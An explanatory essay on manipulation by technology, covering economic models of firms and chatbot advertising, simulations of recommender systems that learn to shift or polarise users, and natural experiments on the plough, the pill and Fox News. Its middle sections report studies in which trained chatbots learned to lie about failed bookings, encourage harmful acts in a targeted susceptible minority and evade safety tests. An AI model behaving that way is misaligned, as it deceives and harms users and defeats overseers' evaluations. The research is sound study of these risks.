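Competition normally punishes firms that serve their customers badly. Hanson and Kysar (1999) argued in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* that it can reward them when people make predictable mistakes, because firms that exploit the mistakes earn more than those that don't. Akerlof and Shiller (2015) likewise argued in *Phishing for Phools* that if people have a weakness firms can profit from, some firm will exploit it.

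Suppose two hotels each need to charge $100 a night for a room to cover their costs. One advertises that price. The other advertises $85 and adds a compulsory $20 fee at checkout, which guests overlook when they book. Guests choose the second hotel and pay $105, and the first must copy it or lose business. Further competition might push the advertised price down to $80, so that guests again pay $100 in total. They would no longer overpay, but some would still book a trip that they wouldn't have taken at the full price.

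No one in this example needs data about individual guests. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), Calo argued that digital commerce makes the problem worse because a company can discover each customer's weaknesses and approach that customer when they are most vulnerable. The company could then replace a fee that fools the average guest with an offer designed for one person. Whether this happens depends on how well the company can identify weaknesses and whether its attempts to exploit them work.

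### When more data helps or harms users

More data can also help a company recommend better products. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023), in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, ask when the help outweighs the harm. In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Each product is good or bad. The user eventually discovers a bad product's faults by using it, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance, hidden costs or exaggerated benefits conceal their faults for a while. The user knows that glossy products exist but can't identify them. At first the platform can't either, but with AI it learns which products are glossy from the behaviour of similar users.

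Take 100 products, each worth $1 to the user for every period of use if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Fifty are good, and 25 of the 50 bad ones are glossy. The user will pay 50 cents for a product chosen at random, and the platform charges exactly that, so she breaks even on average. Now suppose the platform learns which products are glossy:

- If it avoids them, it chooses from 75 products, of which 50 are good. The user pays 50 cents for something worth 67 cents on average.
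- If it offers her a glossy one, she pays 50 cents for nothing. As time passes without bad news, she becomes more confident in the product, and the platform can raise the price towards 67 cents.

The platform's choice between these depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it soon wears off, the user discovers the fault and stops paying, so the platform earns more by steering her to other products, and its data helps her. If the gloss lasts, selling glossy products is more profitable, and the data harms her. The platform's profits rise in both cases. When gloss lasts, a larger catalogue can also make the user worse off, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from. The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), reports the same three results.

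Both the benefit and the harm depend on the assumption that the user doesn't realise what the platform has learned and so never asks why it is offering her this product. If she treated an unexpected offer as a warning, the platform might be unable to profit from its knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people would become warier with experience. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi gives the forces behind impulse buying, which platforms can predict, as a real example of what they might exploit. But the model doesn't measure how many products are glossy or how long the gloss lasts.

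In this model, the user's standards never change. She would object to the product if she knew what it was like, but she fails to notice the harm. Misplaced trust in the platform's choice is enough to make her vulnerable. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a regulator would struggle to help her, because identifying the glossy products requires the platform's own data.

### Advertising and subscriptions on chatbots

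A chatbot company can charge its users, its advertisers or both. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a company without competitors that offers several plans and chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each. OpenAI made this kind of choice for ChatGPT in February 2026, when it let users avoid advertisements by paying or by accepting fewer free messages.

Users in the model differ only in how much they value good answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company needs more computing power to produce better answers. Advertisements make the answers less useful, since a sponsor may distort a product comparison and users may withhold private details that the chatbot needs. But advertisements earn more when the answers are good, because a chatbot that correctly identifies what the user wants can help match advertisements to it.

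If the company relies on subscriptions alone, it offers nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. It could sell them a cheap plan at a profit, but some premium subscribers would switch to it, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from the new subscribers. Advertising can make the cheap plan worth offering. Some users on the plans with the most advertising are better off as a result, including some who would otherwise have had no useful service.

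Users on the other plans lose because the company makes the middle plans worse than they would be without advertising. Premium subscribers, who see no advertisements, then have less reason to downgrade, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Ji and colleagues find that the combined gains of users and the company always rise under their main assumptions, although users as a group may lose. The combined figure excludes advertisers' gains and losses.

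A cap on advertising spares people on the cheap plans some advertisements, but it also leads the company to spend less on the quality of their answers. The company supplies those plans with good answers partly because good answers make the advertisements more valuable, so when it can show fewer advertisements, it earns less from each improvement. Ji and colleagues give an example in which the heaviest advertising destroys 90 per cent of an answer's usefulness. The table shows the results in this example for a user at 0.4 on the scale, according to their formula, and for all users together.

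| Limit on advertising, where 1 is the maximum | Quality supplied to this user | Quality left after advertising | Total benefit to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

With the moderate cap, the company supplies worse answers, but advertising spoils them less, so this user gets about twice as much useful quality. The ban leaves the same user with no useful service, but users as a group still do better than with unlimited advertising, because those who value quality more get a better deal. The moderate cap is best in this example because advertising does so much damage. In other cases, where some users receive no useful service even with unlimited advertising, a slight cap lowers the total benefit to users.

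In the model, cheaper computing improves the service and never increases the amount of advertising any user sees. Total advertising revenue can still grow, because the remaining advertisements accompany better answers. In one example, halving the cost of computing raises this revenue by about 3.6 per cent.

These results show how the incentives could work, but Ji and colleagues did not measure how much advertising harms answers or how much the value of advertising rises when answers improve. They also assume that users know how useful each plan is. This excludes a chatbot whose sponsored advice seems better than it is, which is the danger in the model of glossy products. If advertising does harm that users don't notice, they will accept too much of it, and a stricter cap might be justified.

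### What restrains a company

A company that misleads its users risks its reputation, and the large chatbot companies seem to take this risk seriously. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the companies' own documents as of May 2026. They found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot put labelled advertisements below the answer, and that no company had disclosed an open auction for inserting sponsored content into the answer itself.

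Reputation works less well when users can't tell that anything is wrong. Studies that Qiu and Mei review found that people often fail to notice advertisements in a chatbot's answers. They would find it even harder to notice that a chatbot had chosen favourable sources or described one type of product more warmly than another. Ji and colleagues also cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which labelling a product as an advertisement reduced trust in the AI, even though users had asked for that product. A company that labels its advertisements may therefore lose some trust immediately, while one that hides its sponsors loses trust only if someone finds out.

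Subscriptions give a company a reason to treat users well, because dissatisfied subscribers can cancel. But a company can also keep subscribers through habit or emotional attachment, so it still has an incentive to influence them. A company that sells both subscriptions and advertising also has an incentive to make its ad-supported plan worse, because that makes the premium plan easier to sell. Relying on subscriptions alone would remove that incentive, but in Ji and colleagues' model it leaves half of users without a useful service.

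Rivals without advertisements could attract users who distrust sponsored advice. Qiu and Mei note that Anthropic has promised to show no advertisements in conversations with its Claude chatbot and to keep advertisers from influencing it. Such promises put pressure on other companies only if users can compare the advice and are willing to pay or accept tighter limits on use. In the hotel example, the honest hotel lost its guests because they couldn't see what they were avoiding. The models of glossy products and chatbot plans don't settle what competition would do, since each has a single platform. However, a limited check by Ji and colleagues suggests that a company could still raise prices on some plans and lower them on others under competition.

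Switching can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the quality of advice. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) gives the example of people who use their Google or Meta accounts to sign in to many other websites. Someone who stops trusting the advertisements may still keep the account, because leaving would mean setting up new logins on those sites.

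## Formal models of systems that learn to change their users

The economic models above mostly take people's tastes as given. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that social media algorithms change those tastes. Companies typically design the algorithms to maximise the chance that a user clicks, and the obvious way is to show people what they already like. Russell thought another method would get more clicks: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He argued that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm would learn to make its users more extreme, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

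The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but questioned whether there was evidence that existing ones did. People are hard to change, so the gain from making them more predictable might be tiny compared with random variation in clicks and with the gain from matching their present tastes. A change in what people watch may also reflect new knowledge rather than new tastes. For example, someone who discovers a channel and watches twenty of its videos may have wanted that kind of video all along.

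Researchers have tested Russell's mechanism mostly on simulated users, whose tastes they can set and measure directly.

### Next clicks and long-run reward

A myopic recommender system picks whichever item the user is most likely to click now. Other systems use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward over a series of steps. The length of that series is the system's horizon. YouTube and Meta have worked on recommender systems of this kind, which can give up a click today to get several next week.

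Consider an invented user with broad tastes, who clicks balanced items with probability 0.5 and narrow items with probability 0.3. Each narrow item has a 20 per cent chance of making the user's tastes narrow for good, after which the user clicks narrow items with probability 0.9. A system that always shows balanced items earns an average of 0.5 clicks per step. If it always shows narrow items, the user's tastes are still broad at step t with probability 0.8^(t−1), so the average number of clicks at that step is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.8^(t−1). Over n steps this adds up to

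0.9n − 3(1 − 0.8^n)

The table compares the totals. The last column gives the result if each narrow item has only a 2 per cent chance of changing the user.

| Steps | Always balanced | Always narrow, 20% chance | Always narrow, 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.48 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.19 | 1.98 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 22.6 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 expected clicks for a balanced item with 0.3 for a narrow one, and shows the balanced item. Over 20 steps, narrow items earn about 15 clicks and balanced items earn 10, with the narrow total first moving ahead at six steps. Given only these two options, a system with a 20-step horizon would learn to narrow the user's tastes, although its engineers asked only for clicks and no one intended the shift. It could learn this without any concept of taste, just by finding that long runs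 of narrow items end in many clicks. The myopic system gains nothing from the shift because its reward counts only the next click.

The last column quantifies the blog post's objection by assuming people are ten times harder to change. Narrow items then get fewer clicks over 20 steps and don't take the lead until step 45, when they are ahead by less than a tenth of a click. A system would struggle to detect such a small difference among ordinary variation. But over 100 steps narrow items get 64 clicks to 50, so a weak effect can still be worth pursuing if the horizon is long enough.

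Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general result about systems that can permanently switch a user from one set of tastes to another. If the best average reward is higher after the switch than without it, any such system that maximises reward over a long enough horizon will cause the switch. In the worked example, the averages are 0.9 after the switch and 0.5 without it.

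A myopic system can still change people without gaining from it. Suppose it shows a narrow item one time in 20 to check its predictions, which gives each step a 1 per cent chance of changing the user. The chance of a change within 100 steps is then about 63 per cent. Once the user's clicks change, the system will switch to serving narrow items.

A short horizon can encourage some kinds of harm. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait wins a click now but disappoints users, who then trust the recommendations less and click less often. A system with a longer horizon would count those lost clicks. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the reward for slow forms of influence but not for quick ones.

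### When a myopic system stops being myopic

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates whether engineers can rely on a myopic system to stay myopic. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, such as who visits a news site or what they click. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the shift would improve the system's performance but its learning method doesn't detect this.

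In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent (a program that chooses actions) plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. Cooperation earns more reward in the long run, but an agent that learns only from its current reward should never cooperate. The basic learning method passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with duplicates of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but copies that had happened to cooperate had higher scores when the replacements took place, so cooperation spread.

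The engineers had changed the training method without changing the goal. A company that tries out several versions of a feed for months and keeps the one with the most activity may do something similar by hand. Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed the test even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although its settings gave no weight to future rewards. It tended to repeat its moves, so it was often cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, which made cooperation look better than it was.

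Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and people visit more often if the top article interests them and less often if it doesn't. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The effect appeared only in systems that were already more than 60 per cent accurate. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

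A system can therefore make its user base more predictable by driving away the people it predicts badly, without changing anyone's mind. Someone who saw only that the average user had become more extreme couldn't tell this apart from the process Russell described.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learning programs among separate copies of the environment so that none would benefit from a change it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

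### A system that polarises its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, modelled a recommender system that can gain clicks in the long run by polarising its users. The system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the others. When the system shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research showing that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

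The system learned a strategy with three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and their clicks revealed which side they were on. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans found the same strategy when they tested the system on simulated users it had not encountered before.

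They call this user tampering. They say a system exploits it if the system would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations didn't affect tastes. This definition separates changes in taste that training rewarded from those that were only a side effect. The comparison is easy to make in a simulation, but no company can make it with real users, because what they see affects their tastes.

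Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the polarising strategy with a crude system that showed random articles for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. The crude system earned about as many clicks, yet repeated training runs still ended with the polarising strategy. If real platforms are similar, a company that knew about such a strategy could avoid it and lose few clicks. But the small difference also supports the blog post's doubts, because the larger systems that companies use might miss a small advantage in noisy data. The simple form of Q-learning in the simulation is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, but those larger systems are not.

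### Predicting a shift and judging it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies predict how a recommender system will change users' tastes before deploying it. A company would train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how their tastes would develop under the new system. The method has to assume a rule linking tastes to choices, because clicks don't reveal tastes on their own. A man who keeps clicking on celebrity gossip may love it, or he may be failing to resist it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a proof that behaviour alone can't distinguish between such explanations.

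Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually come to want what they expect the system to offer. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a system can engage them more easily. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged separately by their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

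| System | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column corresponds to engagement, on which the long-run system did best. But it moved users toward a small range of tastes, and what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far.

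The system in the last row lost points when its users' choices scored badly by their original tastes or by the tastes they would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues name a few shifts that they consider safe and treat anything far from them as suspect, without trying to define every bad shift. A policy, meaning a way of choosing items, is safe if it keeps users near those shifts. They call the loss of engagement slight, but the score was 30 per cent lower than the long-run system's and also lower than the myopic system's, so a company would have to care about more than engagement to accept it.

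A company can't observe tastes, so in practice it would have to estimate these scores. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But in one test the unpenalised system's estimated overall score was more than twice its true score, so a company that relied on the estimates could badly underestimate the damage.

Choosing the baseline is also hard. If the standard is a person's original tastes, the system will discourage a beginner from learning to like difficult music. A random feed allows tastes to develop, but it isn't neutral. If most of a site's videos were about celebrities, most of the feed would be too. In the simulation, the random feed shifted users' tastes in the opposite direction from the other systems. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each person with a version of that person who knew about everything available and had time to consider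 it, but nobody can collect data on such people.

In a 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a flaw in each. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to see more of them if he came to believe them, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of these preferences should count. The most cautious standard allows the system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to have. Carroll and colleagues find that this standard sometimes rules out everything except doing nothing.

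Franklin and colleagues suggest asking people which preferences they would like to have and which ways of acquiring them they would accept. For example, someone might want to enjoy exercise, and accept learning to enjoy it through practice but not through hidden prompts. But a system that changes people's tastes might also change their views on which changes are acceptable.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

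A recommender system has to choose from existing items, whereas a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the users rated them, and training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated replies less likely. The model had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it began to behave harmfully in four settings:

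- It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.
- When a booking failed because of a software error, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It left out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- It agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

In the first experiment, every simulated user rewarded these replies, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with their problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated it with a group in which only 2 per cent of users did so. They described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

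The chatbot learned to do this because 98 per cent of users would have rated it badly if it encouraged everyone, whereas it could please them all by adapting to each type of user. It learned the same behaviour when the descriptions no longer said the susceptible users were gullible.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the chatbot scored no worse than the original model. Nearly all the conversations in a random sample would also be fine. The few people who received harmful advice would be unlikely to complain, because they liked it.

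Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour fell little, though it did better on safety tests.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant, which no longer lied about failed bookings, learned to talk users out of travelling instead. The filter found this harder to recognise as harmful.

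The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so none of this required a long horizon. A chatbot's reply can influence the user before the user rates it, so even a system that optimizes only for the next rating can get a higher one through manipulation. Longer conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce much more harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

Most of these results aren't preference shifts in Russell's sense. A user who sought encouragement to take drugs already wanted it when the conversation began, and the chatbot learned to exploit that wish. The chatbot's advice to undecided users comes closest to Russell's claim, because it made them more likely to do something harmful. But Williams and colleagues assumed that these users would enjoy the result and then give better ratings, which they concede was unrealistic.

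*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two competing messages about a real product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the training reinforced the more popular message. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. Another language model then checked the messages for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

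Such content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. With the second training method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama, whose misleading sales pitches rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Dishonesty also did not clearly explain the models' success. With the simpler method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half while its sales barely changed.

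El and Zou also tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants judged which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the trained Llama's description over the original model's 56 per cent of the time. Training had therefore made the descriptions more appealing to people as well as to software. The test didn't establish whether misleading descriptions were more persuasive, and participants didn't have to spend any money.

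### From simulated users to real ones

All the simulations of recommender systems contain an assumption about how people change. Krueger and colleagues made users' interest in a topic grow whenever the system showed it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans made users more polarised when they saw opposing views. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where a system optimising for the long run could benefit from shifting users' tastes, and they note that not every real setting is like that. The simulations therefore show what a system can learn if people respond in these ways, but not whether people do. In the worked example, lowering the probability of a shift from 0.20 to 0.02 reversed the result at 20 steps, and only data from real people can establish the true probability.

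The assumptions may be wrong about the kind of change as well as its size. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) criticises recent models for paying little attention to psychology and making implausible predictions. Real users also have friends, get bored and read things elsewhere, any of which might undo or strengthen a shift.

Another problem is that Llama played both the chatbot and most of its users, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks of Llama that no human shares. Williams and colleagues reply that their main result needs only a small minority of people who reward bad advice. Such people plausibly exist, but the simulation can't measure how many there are or how often they would follow the advice.

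Some evidence from humans supports parts of the mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with participants in the United States, Britain and India that separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and decisions change. Separate measurements matter because a model could learn to use manipulative tactics that are ineffective.

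To test Russell's claim fully, researchers would have to train a system on real people's responses and check whether it learned to change those people. Williams and colleagues decided not to do this with their chatbot because repeatedly deploying it and collecting ratings would have been very costly and might have been unethical. A company that already trains its products on users' responses has much of the necessary data, but it would also need to measure users' tastes in a way that doesn't depend on what its system shows them.

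## Historical studies of how older technologies changed behaviour

The history of older technologies provides some evidence of how much technology changes people. Some of these technologies influenced people directly and others indirectly. If only direct influence had changed people deeply, that would be a reason to consider it especially dangerous.

### How a natural experiment works

DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), cite a survey in which 33 per cent of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, compared with 22 per cent of all respondents. The channel may have misled its viewers, or people who already held this belief may have preferred the channel.

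An experimenter could find out how a technology changes behaviour by giving it to randomly chosen households, but nobody can do that for a technology that spread decades ago. Researchers can instead use a natural experiment, in which the technology reached some places or groups earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied.

Suppose a party wins 40 per cent of the vote in two sets of similar towns, and a new channel then reaches only the first set because of how cable companies negotiated their contracts. If the party's share rises to 43 per cent in the first set and 42 per cent in the second, researchers would attribute one point of the first set's three-point rise to the channel. The other two points must have another cause, since the towns without the channel gained them as well.

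The method fails if whatever brought the technology to one group early also affected the outcome. Researchers therefore check whether the outcome was already diverging between the two groups before the technology arrived. For a technology as old as the plough, no records from that time exist, so they have to look for other evidence.

### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that the plough had shaped beliefs about women. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is harder than hoeing to combine with looking after children. So where farmers used ploughs, men did more of the field work, women worked at home, and people came to see the home as women's natural place.

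Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the idea with records of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups. They matched these groups to the languages people speak today to estimate the share of each population whose ancestors ploughed. The table shows how much lower women's labour force participation is in populations whose ancestors ploughed than in those whose ancestors did not.

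| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Between countries, adjusted for income and historical conditions | 12.4 |
| Between districts of the same country, from surveys | 0.2, indistinguishable from zero |
| Between ethnic groups in the same district, from censuses in eight countries | 4.0 |
| Between daughters of immigrants in the United States | 4.3 to 6.2 |

The first figure is large, since about half of women were in the labour force in the average country. But countries differ in many ways that the adjustments could miss, and comparisons within countries show smaller effects. The district surveys showed no effect, perhaps because they recorded where a woman lived but not her ancestry. In those surveys, people living in districts with a plough heritage were still about 10 points more likely to say that men have more right to scarce jobs, though the evidence for that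 difference is weak.

Societies that already kept women at home might also have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops people's ancestors could grow. Wheat, barley and rye require farmers to prepare a lot of ground quickly, so a plough helps more with them than with sorghum and millet. Soil and climate therefore made some societies more likely to plough, regardless of their views about women.

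This method gives an even larger difference between countries, about 22 points. But land suited to sorghum and millet, which had no clear relationship with plough use, predicted about 19 points more women in the labour force. Crops or climate therefore seem to also affect women's work in ways unrelated to the plough, and the method can't separate those effects from the plough's.

Women born in the United States to immigrant parents face American laws and employers, but their parents may have passed on beliefs from elsewhere. Married women with a plough heritage were 9 to 14 percentage points less likely to work than those without one, and a wife was also less likely to work if her husband's parents came from a plough country. Emigrants aren't typical of the countries they leave, and some settle among people who keep up the old customs, but differences in national laws and job markets can't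 easily explain the gap.

If Boserup was right, ploughing changed people's ideas of what women should do, so later generations judged its effects by standards it had helped to create. A technology that influences people only indirectly can therefore make them stop regarding something as a harm. This weakens the contrast between persuasive technology and a factory that harms people but leaves their judgement intact. Ideas about women's work can also change again quickly. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent.

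### The contraceptive pill, careers and marriage

The US government approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. By 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Single women below the age of majority usually needed a parent's consent to get it, so few of them took it until the late 1960s. States then began to let some minors obtain contraceptives without that consent, and most lowered the age of majority to 18 around the time of the 1971 constitutional amendment that gave 18-year-olds the vote.

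*The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) used differences in when states lowered the age of majority as a natural experiment. The age of majority is useful here because it covers much more than contraception. Among female college graduates, about 10 per cent of those born in 1945 first took the pill at around 18 to 20, compared with 30 per cent of those born in 1950.

Careers and marriages changed soon afterwards. Women made up 10 per cent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. Almost half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of those born in 1957.

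The pill could have caused these changes by reducing two drawbacks of long professional training for women. Before the pill, a woman starting such training had to abstain from sex or accept a considerable risk of pregnancy. In typical use, about 3 in 100 women on the pill become pregnant in a year, compared with 12 for condoms and 20 for diaphragms. A woman who put off marriage until she finished training also risked finding that most of the men she might have married were taken. Once other people could delay marriage too, that risk fell. The pill could therefore have changed the decisions even of women who never took it.

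Goldin and Katz (2000), in a working paper with the same title, described their evidence as a "collage". Much of it consists of changes that happened at about the same time, when feminism, laws against discrimination and legal abortion were also changing women's lives. Comparing states helps to rule out changes that affected the whole country equally, but states that allowed young women the pill early may have been changing in other ways. Some single women also got the pill before the law allowed, for example by pretending to be engaged. The pill may therefore have caused only part of the rise from 10 to 36 per cent among law students.

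### Fox News and voting

Fox News launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available in 20 per cent of American towns with cable. Access depended partly on when a town's cable company signed with the channel, so neighbouring towns could get it in different years. AT&T Broadband, which had taken over a company that signed early, offered Fox in 32.5 per cent of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5 per cent.

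DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without Fox News on cable. After adjusting for location and the local cable system, they found that towns with Fox had not voted differently in 1996, and had not been moving towards the Republicans before then. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox. They estimate that Fox added about 200,000 Republican votes nationwide. This was a small part of the overall swing to the Republicans, but they think it probably decided the very close 2000 election.

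Most people in these towns didn't watch Fox, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. The persuasion rate, here the share of viewers not already voting Republican whom the channel won over, takes account of this. In comparisons within congressional districts, Fox's availability raised the Republican share by 0.42 points and the audience by an estimated 12.7 per cent of residents. A small correction for turnout multiplies the result by 1.024, so the rate is

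1.024 × 0.42/12.7 = 0.034, or 3.4 per cent

The rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer.

| Towns compared within the same | Viewers who watched at all in the past week | Viewers who watched for at least half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| County | 8.3% | 28.3% |

The stricter definition gives higher rates because it attributes the same change in votes to fewer people. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate rates in the same range for other political messages, such as 8 per cent for a 30-second advertisement shown in a laboratory and 11 per cent for a free subscription to the *Washington Post*. But in the newspaper experiment, people who received the right-wing *Washington Times* also moved slightly towards the Democrats, though this may have been chance, so the *Post*'s effect is hard to attribute to its political slant.

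Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox hardly covered. The channel therefore seems to have affected general political views as well as opinions of George W. Bush. Turnout rose too, especially in Democratic districts, so some of the extra votes probably came from conservatives who would otherwise not have voted.

The effect had not faded by 2004, although it should have if viewers had learned to allow for the channel's slant. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that people may make too little allowance for a bias even when they know about it, but a growing audience could also explain the result. If they are right, telling users that advice is biased may not protect them much.

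The finding depends on how researchers analyse the data. An earlier draft reported no effect. If every town counts equally regardless of size, the estimate within congressional districts falls to 0.14 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Within counties it is still 0.4 points.

### Soap operas and cable television

Television can also change private life. Soap operas on the Brazilian network Globo typically portrayed small families. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) compared areas that began receiving Globo's signal at different times. They found that women in areas with the signal had fewer children, and that the effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents there were also more likely to name children after soap opera characters. This suggests that the stories influenced viewers, and that the effect didn't come only from people spending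 their evenings watching television.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied women in rural India over three years as cable television reached some of their villages. In the villages that got cable, women became less likely to say domestic violence was acceptable and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more independence, and fertility fell. Some women may have just learned which answers sounded modern, though this is less likely to explain the fall in fertility.

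Many people would welcome these changes in India, so a large direct influence isn't necessarily very harmful. The persuasion rate doesn't fit either case well, because it is meant for messages whose sender wants a particular response, and a soap opera isn't an appeal to viewers to have fewer children.

### How the two groups compare

| Technology | Main kind of influence | What changed | Period over which it changed | Did anyone aim at the change? |
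|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plough | Indirect | Fewer women worked outside the home | Centuries or longer | No |
| Pill | Indirect | Graduates married later, more trained for professions | About ten years | Partly, since campaigners wanted better birth control |
| Fox News | Direct | More people voted Republican | Four years | The study doesn't establish this |
| Brazilian soap operas | Direct | Women had fewer children | Decades | Probably not |
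| Indian cable television | Mixed | Women's attitudes changed, fertility fell | Up to three years | Probably not |

The plough's 12.4 points cannot be compared directly with the 0.4 to 0.7 points for Fox News, because the plough figure compares populations whose ancestors all ploughed with populations whose ancestors never did, while most people in towns where Fox News was available never watched it. The Fox News persuasion rates of 3 to 28 per cent allow for this, and they overlap with the estimates for the plough.

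The two effects overlap, but a percentage point of votes has different consequences from a percentage point of women in work. Casting a different vote takes a few minutes, while staying out of work for decades affects a woman's income and independence. But a few votes can decide who governs a country.

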